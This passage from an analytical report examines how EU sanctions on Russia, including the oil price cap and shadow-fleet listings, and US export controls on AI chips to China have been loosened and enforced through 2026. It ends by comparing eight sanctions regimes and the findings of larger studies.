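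France's motive does not look like fatigue. A French diplomatic source cited "a specific national security issue", and Euronews' *EU renews Russia sanctions but removes Usmanov at France's request* (2026) links Usmanov's removal to a prisoner release with Azerbaijan. In return for the removals, the EU avoided five renewals that would have fallen due before September 2029, and one government could have used any of them to make new demands. The longer term also means that, until 2029, a single government cannot end the listings early by veto. It needs the others to agree, much like a UN member facing sanctions without an end date.

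### How the oil price cap works

In 2022 the G7 wanted to cut Russia's oil income without taking so much oil off the market that prices jumped. From that December, companies in coalition countries could ship, insure or finance Russian crude for buyers outside the coalition only if the buyer paid no more than $60 a barrel. The coalition could set this condition because Western insurers covered about nine-tenths of the world's ocean-going ships, and Greek companies owned many of the tankers.

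The price cap applies only to cargoes that use Western services such as shipping and insurance. In July 2026 Russia's main export blend, Urals, sold for about $67.50 a barrel, while the EU's cap stood at $44.10. A cargo of 700,000 barrels would have brought in about $47 million at the market price and $31 million at the cap. A seller could spend up to $16 million more on the voyage to avoid Western ships and insurers and still earn more than by complying. Lowering the cap reduces Russia's income from cargoes that comply, but it also gives sellers more reason to avoid Western services.

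Prices since 2021 suggest that the cap has had a limited effect. Urals sold for about $2 a barrel less than Brent, the international benchmark, in 2021. The average discount grew to about $25 in 2022, when many European buyers stopped buying Russian oil, although the cap was in force for less than a month that year. It then shrank to about $20 in 2023 and $13 in 2024. Kommersant's *ЕС на год сохранил потолок цен на российскую нефть* notes that Russian oil often sold above the cap in 2023. Kommersant belongs to Usmanov, but the article's figures come from the International Energy Agency as well as Russia's finance ministry. The discount passed $20 again at the end of 2025, after the United States had sanctioned Russia's two largest oil companies.

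The EU cut its price cap on Russian oil to $47.60 a barrel in its 18th package, adopted in July 2025, and agreed to keep adjusting it to 15% below the average market price. The next adjustment lowered it to $44.10, which implies an average price of about $52. The war with Iran then pushed oil prices up, and by July 2026 the formula would have raised the cap to about $58.50, according to Großwald's *EU's 21st Sanctions Package Freezes the Russian Oil Cap at USD 44.10*. The EU instead suspended the adjustment until 15 July 2027, subject to an interim review (Steptoe's *EU Council Adopts 21st Sanctions Package Against Russia* (2026)).

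### Listing the shadow fleet

Russia and its traders responded to the cap by assembling a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers with obscure owners and insurance from outside the coalition. Estimates of its size run from several hundred ships to more than a thousand, depending on what counts as a shadow tanker. The fleet has probably cost Russia more than $10 billion, according to a European Commission report that The Kyiv Independent obtained in November 2026.

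In June 2024 the EU began listing individual ships, which bars them from its ports and from a wide range of services. The totals below account for removals and for ships added between sanctions packages.

| Date | Ships added in the package | Total listed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 27 | 27 |
| December 2024 | 52 | 79 |
| February 2025 | 74 | 153 |
| May 2025 | 189 | 342 |
| July 2025 | 105 | 444 |
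| October 2025 | 117 | 557 |
| April 2026 | 46 | 632 |
| July 2026 | 41 | 673 |

Shadow tankers already operate without most European services, so an EU listing hurts them mainly if ports and buyers elsewhere also turn them away. The EU has therefore turned to the businesses that serve the ships. In April 2026 it banned transactions with an oil terminal at Karimun in Indonesia and created a legal basis for banning all maritime services for Russian oil, to be used in coordination with the G7 (The Brussels Times' *EU tightens sanctions on Russia’s ‘shadow fleet,’ energy trade loopholes*). In July it listed five vessels that refuel shadow tankers (The Maritime Executive's *EU Expands Shipping and Tanker Bans in 21st Russian Sanctions Package* (2026)) and, for the first time, a crewing agency. It also gave itself the power to confiscate and sell a detained ship's cargo.

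The fleet has also adapted by making more use of the Russian flag. In September 2026 tankers flying it carried 36% of Russia's oil, and their number had more than doubled in a year, according to *Inside the legal design of America's Russia sanctions U-turn*, by the illicit-finance consultant Miyares (2026). The flag makes ships easier to identify, but a European navy that boarded one would risk a confrontation with Russia.

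### Exemptions and third countries

The 21st package, adopted on 23 July 2026, contained 218 listings, the most in four years. Individual governments also kept out measures against people and trade they wanted to protect. Bulgaria kept Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, off the list. Portugal and France blocked a ban on Russian cod and Alaskan pollock, according to The Moscow Times' *EU Agrees 21st Sanctions Package Against Russia* (2026). The governments put off a visa ban on Russians who had fought in Ukraine, and the package spared a Russian-owned alumina refinery in Ireland.

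Greece held out longest. It won an exemption that lets EU companies keep shipping Russian liquefied natural gas (LNG) to countries outside the EU, under contracts signed before the invasion and up to 2025 volumes. The main beneficiary is reportedly the Greek shipping company Dynagas. The exemption lasts a year but renews automatically unless governments act, so if ending it requires unanimity, Greece can keep it indefinitely. CoCom's unanimity rule helped preserve controls by making it hard to remove items from the control list, but the EU's weakens new sanctions because each government can demand an exemption in return for its vote.

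Some exemptions serve allies outside the EU. Oil from Sakhalin-2, a project in Russia's Far East, is exempt from the price cap to protect Japan's energy security (European Interest's *EU adopts new sanctions package against Russia*). In July 2026 the EU extended this exemption to March 2028, along with one for South Korean LNG. Australia bans Russian oil but allows imports of fuel that countries such as India refine from it.

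Restricted goods also reach Russia through its neighbours. EU exports to Kyrgyzstan rose several-fold after 2022, which the small Kyrgyz economy could hardly explain. The EU gave itself the power to restrict exports to such countries in June 2023 but did not use it until April 2026, when it stopped sales of radios and computer-controlled machine tools to Kyrgyzstan. It has more often listed individual firms. The July package put 51 more under tighter export restrictions, some of them in China, India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates (EEAS's *21st package of sanctions*). Smugglers can replace a listed trading company more easily than a transit country, so the lists need constant updating. Sanctions lists could not have stopped Russia from buying shells and missiles from North Korea, which was already under heavy sanctions.

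### American policy since January 2025

The United States had done much of this updating, but it has stalled on updating enforcement against third parties since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, according to a 2025 Chatham House paper. The American rules stayed the same while Russia's suppliers could set up companies under new names. The United States also kept its price cap at $60 when Britain and others followed the EU's cut.

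American policy reversed in October 2025, when the United States sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil producers, a week after Britain did. The next day the EU adopted its 19th sanctions package, which included a ban on Russian LNG imports from 2027 (Euro2day's *Νέο πακέτο ευρω-κυρώσεων κατά της Μόσχας, χτυπά στην ενέργεια*).

The Iran war reversed American policy again. In March 2026, with the Strait of Hormuz effectively closed, the US Treasury issued a 30-day licence for trade in Russian oil already at sea. It extended the licence in April and May, then let it lapse on 17 June. Trump said the sanctions could return "because the oil is now flowing", as The Moscow Times' *White House Allows Russian Oil Sanctions Waiver to Expire for Third Time* (2026) reports.

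In September Trump signed the Lindsey Graham Act, which threatened tariffs of up to 100% on the largest buyers of Russian energy. China, India and Turkey, its main targets, had bought about 92% of Russia's crude exports since late 2022. Within weeks Trump agreed with Vladimir Putin that Russia would supply diesel to the United States and world markets. On 9 October the Treasury licensed sales of Russian diesel worldwide until April 2027. On 16 October, two days before the Act's measures were due to take effect, Trump waived them.

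Miyares points out that the diesel Russia promised would meet less than two weeks of American demand. A 2022 law still bans Russian oil products from the United States, so importers there risk losing their cargo even with a Treasury licence. Most of the diesel will probably go to other countries, whose traders can now pay for it in dollars. Russia gave Ukraine no ceasefire or other concession in return. Miyares's article is an opinion piece, but the licence and the waiver support her main point that traders and banks now have less reason to fear American penalties.

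The Treasury also extended a waiver for Lukoil's filling stations outside Russia until 25 April 2027, according to The National's *US extends sanctions waiver on Russia's Lukoil until 2027* (2026). This waiver is a smaller concession because it forbids sending money to Russia.

### What Russia earned from its oil

Russia earned $101 billion from crude exports in 2025 and $102 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about a third more per month, according to the most recent figures, in the Commission's November report on the price cap. Monthly revenue rose from $6 billion in February to $11.3 billion in March, fell over the summer and reached $14.5 billion in September. The Commission attributes the increase to the war in the Middle East.

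The Commission also estimates that Russia would have earned $30 billion more from seaborne crude without the cap, and $10–15 billion more from oil products since March. The Commission was judging its own policy, and its estimates depend on what Russia would have charged without the cap, which nobody can observe. An EU source quoted by Agence Europe (2026) credited the cap with a 30% fall in Russia's revenues in 2025, but world oil prices fell by about a seventh that year, which accounts for part of the drop. The sanctions probably cost Russia tens of billions of dollars through discounts and shipping costs, but events in the Gulf changed its income more in one month than most changes to the cap could have.

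Ukrainian drone attacks on refineries also helped cut Russia's seaborne exports of oil products by a third, which makes it harder to attribute any loss of income to sanctions alone.

### Tired or adapted

The evidence of fatigue is strongest in the United States. It eased the sanctions in March, when fuel became expensive, and let the licence lapse when it expected oil to flow again. It eased them further in October, when Brent was above $105 a barrel and American diesel cost $6.31 a gallon, up from $3.65 a year earlier. The earlier inequality predicts this when the cost of complying rises. But the Trump administration had stopped updating its enforcement more than a year before the price shock, so it may also have valued the sanctions less from the start.

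The EU faced the same oil prices but kept tightening sanctions. On 16 November 2026 it listed another 12 people and 101 entities, including nearly 50 financial institutions and traders in the UAE, China, Seychelles and Oman (Report's *EU Council imposes additional sanctions against 12 individuals, 101 entities* (2026)). That month the Commission also rejected an American proposal to resume buying Russian gas (UA.News' *The EU has approved a new package of sanctions against Russia* (2026)), which would have appealed to a government that was simply tired of the costs.

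The EU is less resolute than the number of listings suggests, however. Freezing the cap or listing a Russian bank hurts almost nobody in Europe, while measures that would have hurt Greek shipowners or fish importers failed or came with exemptions. Diplomats told The Moscow Times that after 21 packages, finding targets that all 27 governments accept is increasingly difficult. The EU has avoided many smaller sacrifices while keeping its largest, the loss of Russian energy.

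The EU has adapted its procedures, with longer renewals and rules that follow the ships and traders. It cannot easily replace American pressure on buyers in China and India, most of which need dollars more than they need European insurance. The war has continued, so even the tighter sanctions have not achieved their main purpose. The American diesel licence runs out in April 2027. The EU's economic sanctions expire that July, two weeks after the price cap is due to start adjusting again, and any one of the 27 member governments can block their renewal.

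## How controls on AI chips have been loosened and enforced (2022–2026)

The controls on AI chips depend mainly on the United States, which decides by itself what American chip companies may sell to China, whereas the EU's sanctions on Russia need the agreement of 27 governments. The Netherlands and Japan partly match the American controls by restricting sales of their own chipmaking machines, but no treaty commits the three countries to keep the restrictions. Even so, these national export controls are the only sustained attempt so far to restrict AI compute across borders, and the United States has tightened and loosened them several times since 2022.

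The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the US controls on AI chips. The first, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), took effect on 7 October 2022. BIS wanted to keep China from using advanced chips to design nuclear weapons and missiles, build military AI and monitor its population. It called the control unilateral and committed to replacing it if an international export-control group adopted a shared one.

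American rules also cover many goods made abroad with US technology, such as the chips TSMC makes in Taiwan for Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer. China could also use chipmaking machines from allied countries to make its own AI chips. In October 2023 BIS tightened its limits on these machines, apparently to match recent Dutch and Japanese restrictions, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing circuits, still expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would give allies 150 days to adopt similar restrictions before the United States applied its own rules to their exports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

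### Performance limits and the chips designed to fit under them

The 2022 rule scored a chip by multiplying how many trillion operations it could perform per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 4,800. Exporters needed a licence to send a chip to China if it scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. BIS would normally refuse the licence.

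A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so a designer could avoid the rule by keeping the chip below either one. Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower connections but about the same processing power for AI.

BIS rewrote the limits in October 2023 because some chips below them were "still useful for training advanced AI", as quoted by Export Compliance Daily. It dropped the test of connection speed, so a score of 4,800 was enough on its own to restrict a chip. It also restricted lower-scoring chips with enough performance per square millimetre. This "performance density" test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips into the equivalent of a restricted one, according to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. At moderate densities, the control began at a score of 2,400.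 Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 2,368.

CoCom had raised its computer limits because ordinary machines kept improving, whereas the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to widen its controls because a company was designing products around them. When companies complained about the short notice in 2022, BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts.

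### Changes to the rules since 2022

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First limits on AI chips for China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | New limits, covering 43 countries and Chinese-owned companies anywhere | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Worldwide rule with three tiers of countries | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Decision not to enforce the three-tier rule | Looser |
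| Mid-2025 | Renewed permission for H20 sales | Looser |
| September 2025 | Rule on subsidiaries of listed companies | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Suspension of the subsidiaries rule | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad | Tighter |

The Biden administration published the three-tier AI Diffusion Rule in its last days in office. It gave 18 countries almost unrestricted access to American chips, and no access to China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes. Dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, got national quotas. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares this to the rationing system the Allies used in the First World War.

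The quotas were a response to Chinese companies' use of chips outside China. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of the rule, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was among the largest customers of several American cloud companies. He also said Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data centres, roughly Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024.

Companies were due to comply with the three-tier rule from 15 May 2025. Shortly before then, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The administration took eighteen months to produce a replacement.

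The H20 ban was even shorter. When the United States began requiring licences for the chip in April 2025, Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). The US government cleared the H20 for sale again a few months later.

The rule on subsidiaries covered more than chips. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies that need licences for American goods, but their unlisted subsidiaries did not need them. The rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by one or more listed companies. BIS published it on 30 September 2025 and suspended it from 10 November. In return, China suspended its restrictions on rare earth exports, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains. A year later the two governments extended their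 trade truce, and BIS extended the suspension to match.

This loosening was a trade rather than a sign of fatigue. In the 1950s, China had pressed Japan by refusing to sell it coal and iron ore, and rare earths gave China similar leverage over the United States. A target that supplies something the sponsor needs can withhold it at any time, making enforcement more damaging to the sponsor.

### The H200 licences

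In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is from Nvidia's Hopper generation, two generations behind its newest chips. But its score of about 16,000 is more than three times the 2022 limit and nearly seven times the H20's.

In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of applications to export certain AI chips to China. Eligible chips had a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. A seller could ship to China at most half as many units of a product as it had shipped to American customers. The seller had to show that the exports would not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment. Chinese buyers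 had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely.

BIS still presumed that it would deny licences for chips going to Chinese companies outside China. So ByteDance could apply for H200s for a data centre in Shanghai, but had little chance of getting them for one in Malaysia.

The US government also takes a share of the money, because the chips pass through the United States for testing and face a 25% tariff there. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that this higher tariff, which covers chips with the same performance, arrived alongside the rule. In the earlier inequality, a sponsor weighed its exporters' lost trade against the benefits of enforcement. With the tariff, the government also loses revenue if it stops the exports.

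In February Nvidia had a licence to export a small number of H200s to China but had not sold any, and it did not know whether China would let them in, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. By May the United States had approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each. Nvidia had still delivered none, because the buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

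Sales picked up in the autumn. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of Hopper products to China for the quarter ending on 25 October 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that, at about the same time, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China. It also reports that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

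The quarter's $2.4 billion in licensed sales works out to $4,000 for each of the 600,000 chips reported in Hong Kong, but an H200 sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Most of those chips therefore cannot have come from those sales, unless the reported number is much too high.

On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. It gave no reason. By then the American government had allowed the trade for almost a year, and China had been the main obstacle to it.

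### Renting chips in third countries

The 2023 rule stopped Chinese-owned companies from buying restricted chips abroad but did not clearly stop them from renting access to chips owned by others. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of AI chips, partly to serve Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

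Companies that the controls are meant to deny compute can still get it by renting chips in Malaysia. This involves no smuggling, and every party can follow the rules as BIS enforces them. CoCom's controls were also weakest on goods that went first to countries outside the group, but those goods had to cross another border before the Soviet Union could use them.

BIS restricted the practice on 19 November 2026. Anyone who supplies chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the data centre will give companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million points of combined performance. That equals about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit applies across linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting the chips among several buildings. Existing providers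 above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it says pose "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". American-owned companies that file reports are exempt, as are the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. The rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, although it brings back licence requirements for some of the same countries.

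BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. BIS had also supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought existing law might not be enough. It now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited renting remote access to the chips. That position could expose companies to penalties for business that BIS had appeared to permit, and it gives them an argument if they challenge the rule.

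The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new restrictions might cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44–62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia replied that its backlog of orders was large enough to keep its total revenue unchanged. If Nvidia is right, tighter controls cost it almost nothing while chips are scarce, because other customers will buy the chips that China cannot. The controls would reduce its revenue once supply caught up with demand, and by then fewer people might support them.

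### Smuggling and prosecutions

Illegal sales have continued alongside the licensed ones. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that Senator Mike Rounds's office cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with transactions of more than $100 million. That makes at least $800 million in total, but the estimate includes only discovered networks and doesn't give the number of chips sold. Some of the goods reportedly reached military research institutes and companies linked to the Chinese army.

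In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with conspiring to send American AI technology to China illegally. The servers and other technology were worth $2.5 billion, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, citing NBC. If prosecutors prove this, the group's trade was worth about as much as Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October.

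In November 2025, prosecutors indicted three Chinese nationals over shipments through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. A House committee has concluded that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its model.

A year later, allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia partner, had diverted chips to China led almost immediately to new BIS rules, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the leading advocate of sales to China, resigned in a related scandal and returned eleven days later. As with Toshiba Machine in 1987, publicly exposing one company tightened enforcement more than years of concern about diversion had.

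BIS leaves much of the checking to companies. Under the H200 rule, exporters certify their own supply figures and private laboratories test the chips. The November rule requires suppliers to ask foreign data centres who owns their customers, and to treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. This moves part of the cost of enforcement (P in the earlier inequality) from the government to businesses, but it relies on sellers to investigate buyers when they have a financial interest in making the sale.

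The Senate passed a bill to make detection more likely. It would pay informants 10–30% of the fines that result from their information and require BIS to begin a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill still needed to pass the House.

### Bills to track chips

The Chip Security Act would require Commerce to ensure that exporters can verify whether advanced chips abroad have gone to a prohibited country. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictments. The approved version did not require companies to install location tracking or a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Commerce could accept on-site audits or other checks instead.

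Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, so a data centre could prepare for the inspectors. A treaty's inspectors would face the same problem. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, also criticises Commerce's one-year deadline for imposing the requirement.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. Three companies that wrote to Congress supporting the bill develop location technology, so they also had an interest in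 the outcome.

Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster's account. It announced on 30 November that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can report where its processors are, so that the US government can audit them.

The bill's prospects improved that week, when congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They also agreed to attach the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales to China of chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the one after the H200's, for at least 18 months. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded Congress to drop a bill giving American buyers priority over Chinese ones, much as steelmakers had persuaded it to pass the Byrd Amendment. The dropped bill's sponsor, Senator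 Jim Banks, says Nvidia spent $5 million lobbying against it.

### Whether to sell

The best argument for selling the H200 is that China will get computing power regardless, and that the United States is safer if that power comes from American chips. Chinese developers who can buy from Nvidia have less reason to adapt their software to chips made by Huawei, its main Chinese rival. The sales also divert revenue that Chinese manufacturers could spend on catching up to American companies, which can use it to stay ahead. Washington can preserve the American lead by withholding the newest chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the rule by saying that controlled sales would strengthen American technology. Huang has said that the Chinese market for AI chips could reach about $50 billion in the coming years.

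Huawei's progress gives this argument some support. Its Ascend 910C became a usable but slower alternative to Nvidia's chips after the controls began, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. But the Chinese government also funds domestic chipmakers for its own reasons, and might have done so without the controls. The argument about revenue is weaker. Nvidia reported 73% revenue growth for the quarter that ended in January 2026, before it had earned anything from H200 sales to China.

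Opponents reply that the controls exist to limit Chinese computing power, so selling the H200 defeats much of their purpose. The chip can train modern AI models, and BIS cannot easily check whether a civilian buyer is helping the Chinese army. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have about as much processing power as four million H20s and would be a large addition to China's supply even if the United States exported no newer chips.

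Chinese companies' behaviour supports the view that the controls have limited them. They rented chips across South-East Asia, and smugglers found buyers for restricted chips, which would make little sense if Huawei could meet their needs. Chinese companies' continued demand for American chips after four years of restrictions also weakens the case for selling chips to keep China dependent.

The Chinese government sees that dependence as a danger. It restricted H200 imports to promote domestic chips and reportedly worried that chips passing through the United States might contain hidden vulnerabilities. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said before BIS issued its January rule that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to Roy (2026) in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. Licensed sales cannot keep a country dependent if its government will not let the chips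 in. China's restrictions also limited how much computing power it gained from the looser controls, so the H200 policy has not fully tested either side's prediction.

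## What the cases share, where they differ, and what larger studies find

In the table below, the states that "defected" include those that broke the rules, tolerated violations or loosened the rules themselves.

| Regime | Duration | First visible erosion | Who defected | First kind of erosion | Did enforcement recover? | Core aim met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodesia | 1965–1979 | 1966 | South Africa and Portugal, then Britain and the United States | Third states' compliance | Partly, from 1974 | Yes, with the guerrilla war |
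| CoCom | 1950–1994 | 1954 | Its members, mostly by agreement | Rules | Yes, after 1979 and 1987 | Unclear |
| Iraq | 1990–2003 | 1991 | Jordan, Turkey and Syria, the first two with American waivers | Third states' compliance | Only at sea | Yes |
| Libya | 1992–2003, suspended from 1999 | 1996 | African governments | Third states' compliance | No | Yes |
| North Korea | Since 2006 | 2011 | China and Russia | Monitoring | Briefly, in 2017 | No |
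| Iran | Since 2006, with a break | 2021 | Chinese refineries, then Russia and China | Enforcement | Only through a blockade | Unclear |
| Russia | Since 2014 | 2023 | Transit countries and oil traders, then the United States | Third states' compliance | In the EU | No |
| AI chips | Since 2022 | 2025 | The United States | Rules | Partly, in November 2026 | Too early to tell |

Some entries in the table are judgement calls. It dates the erosion of the Iran sanctions from 2021, when oil exports began to recover, rather than from 2018, because the EU's opposition that year had little effect. Nvidia's early chips for China stayed within the limits, so they count as avoidance rather than erosion.

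The sanctions on Rhodesia, Iraq and Libya met their core aims even though all three had begun to leak within about four years, so erosion did not decide whether sanctions succeeded. In each case the sponsors or the UN kept control of something the target wanted and smugglers could not supply. Rhodesia sold its asbestos but could not get diplomatic recognition. Iraq sold cheap oil to its neighbours, but most of its oil money stayed in a UN account. African presidents flew to Libya despite the UN flight ban, but its foreign accounts remained frozen. North Korea, by contrast, mainly needed materials and know-how, which smugglers could supply.

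Whether the rules or compliance with them eroded first depended partly on who could change the rules. No government can loosen UN sanctions by itself, so one that wants to trade usually breaks them instead. CoCom's members and the United States could rewrite their own lists, and in both cases the rules eroded first. The EU needs unanimity to change its sanctions, and goods reached Russia through countries that had never agreed to them.

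In every case except Libya and North Korea (six of the eight), a sponsor was among those that loosened the rules or tolerated violations. Governments therefore erode sanctions they designed themselves, as well as those that others impose on them.

Enforcement usually recovered after a shock. The invasion of Afghanistan and the Toshiba scandal revived CoCom, North Korea's nuclear tests led Chinese customs officers to enforce the sanctions, and the Megaspeed allegations led to new chip rules. The EU, which has tightened its Russia sanctions package by package, comes closest to improving enforcement through routine work.

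### Testing the possible causes

Costs to neighbours explain the Iraq case best. Jordan, Turkey and Syria had a lot of trade to lose, and they did most of the illegal trade. In the Rhodesian case, neighbours' political aims mattered too. Zambia and Mozambique both wanted majority rule, so Zambia pressed for stricter enforcement despite heavy losses, and Mozambique gave up its railway and port income to close the border in 1976. South Africa, much the richest of the three, never complied. Whether a neighbour enforces sanctions therefore depends on how much it wants them to succeed as well as on how much it loses.

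Humanitarian harm explains weaker enforcement in fewer cases than the debate about sanctions might suggest. It weakened support for the Iraq embargo, but Jordan was importing Iraqi oil in 1991, eight years before UNICEF's survey of child deaths, and Iraq's neighbours rejected the "smart sanctions" plan, which would have let most civilian goods in. Russia cited the suffering of North Korean civilians, but it closed the panel only after it had started buying North Korean shells. Nobody defended selling computers to the Soviet Union on humanitarian grounds. Civilian suffering gives governments a respectable reason to stop enforcing sanctions, but most governments in these cases also had another reason.

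Domestic industry helped weaken enforcement where the sponsors' own companies sold the restricted goods or needed to buy them. Examples are oil and chrome in Rhodesia, computers under CoCom, Greek shipping in the Russia sanctions, and Nvidia's chips. Industry explains little about Libya or North Korea. In the Iran case, companies strengthened enforcement, because most large European firms complied with American sanctions that their governments opposed.

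A change of government can tighten enforcement as well as loosen it. British prosecutions over Rhodesia rose after Labour returned to office in 1974, and a new Hungarian leadership unblocked an EU package in 2026, whereas American enforcement against Russia stalled after January 2025. *Political Institutions, Coercive Diplomacy, and the Duration of Economic Sanctions* (McGillivray and Stam, 2004) examined whether changes of leader were related to the end of sanctions, using 272 observations of 47 sanctions. It used a hazard model, which estimates how likely sanctions are to end at a given point if they have lasted until then. A change of leader was strongly related to the end of sanctions in non-democratic states, whether sponsor or target, but made no difference in democracies.

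That finding seems to contradict the American cases because the study measures when sanctions end, and a new president can stop penalising buyers without repealing the sanctions. In data on duration, American sanctions on Iran look uninterrupted after 2020, although Iran's oil exports were recovering.

Great-power rivalry can strengthen or weaken restrictions, depending on who the rivals are. Rivalry with the target held CoCom together and is the reason for the chip controls. But when the Security Council's permanent members were rivals, the North Korea panel was closed and the Iran panel never started work. Fear of depending on Soviet chrome also gave Congress an argument for buying it from Rhodesia. Sanctions can erode without great-power rivalry, as those on Libya did in the 1990s, but rivalry makes monitoring harder to restore because a rival permanent member can veto any new panel.

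Iraq, and Libya until August 1998, fit the idea that sanctions erode when the target has no credible way to end them. Libya handed over the suspects within eight months of the Security Council's promise to suspend the sanctions automatically once it did so. Rhodesia is a counterexample, because everyone knew that majority rule would end the sanctions, yet oil still got through within months. CoCom is another, because its controls lasted 44 years with no set condition for ending them. A clear exit mainly gives the target a reason to concede and does less to keep third countries from trading with it. Even a clear exit is worth little if the country imposing the sanctions may ignore it, as the United States did when it left the Iran deal in 2018.

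None of these causes fits all eight cases. Eight cases are also too few to separate the effects of six causes that often occur together, as four of them did in Iraq. Larger studies can separate these effects better, but most measure whether the target gave in rather than whether countries enforced the sanctions.

### Success rates by purpose

Common estimates put the success rate of sanctions at about a third. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation (2022) gives 30%, citing a study by Felbermayr and others. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report in *How and When Do Sanctions Work?* that sanctions fail in about two-thirds of the almost 200 cases in the Peterson Institute for International Economics' database.

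A single success rate ignores differences in purpose. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium's *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012) distinguishes three purposes: coercing a target into changing its behaviour, constraining what it can do, and signalling that it has broken an international norm. The Consortium's sixteen research teams divided each UN regime into episodes, starting a new one whenever the measures or their main purpose changed, and recorded more than 280 variables for each episode. *The effectiveness of United Nations targeted sanctions* (Biersteker, Tourinho and Eckert, 2016) points out that practitioners and journalists usually judge all the sanctions on a country together, which obscures the differences between episodes.

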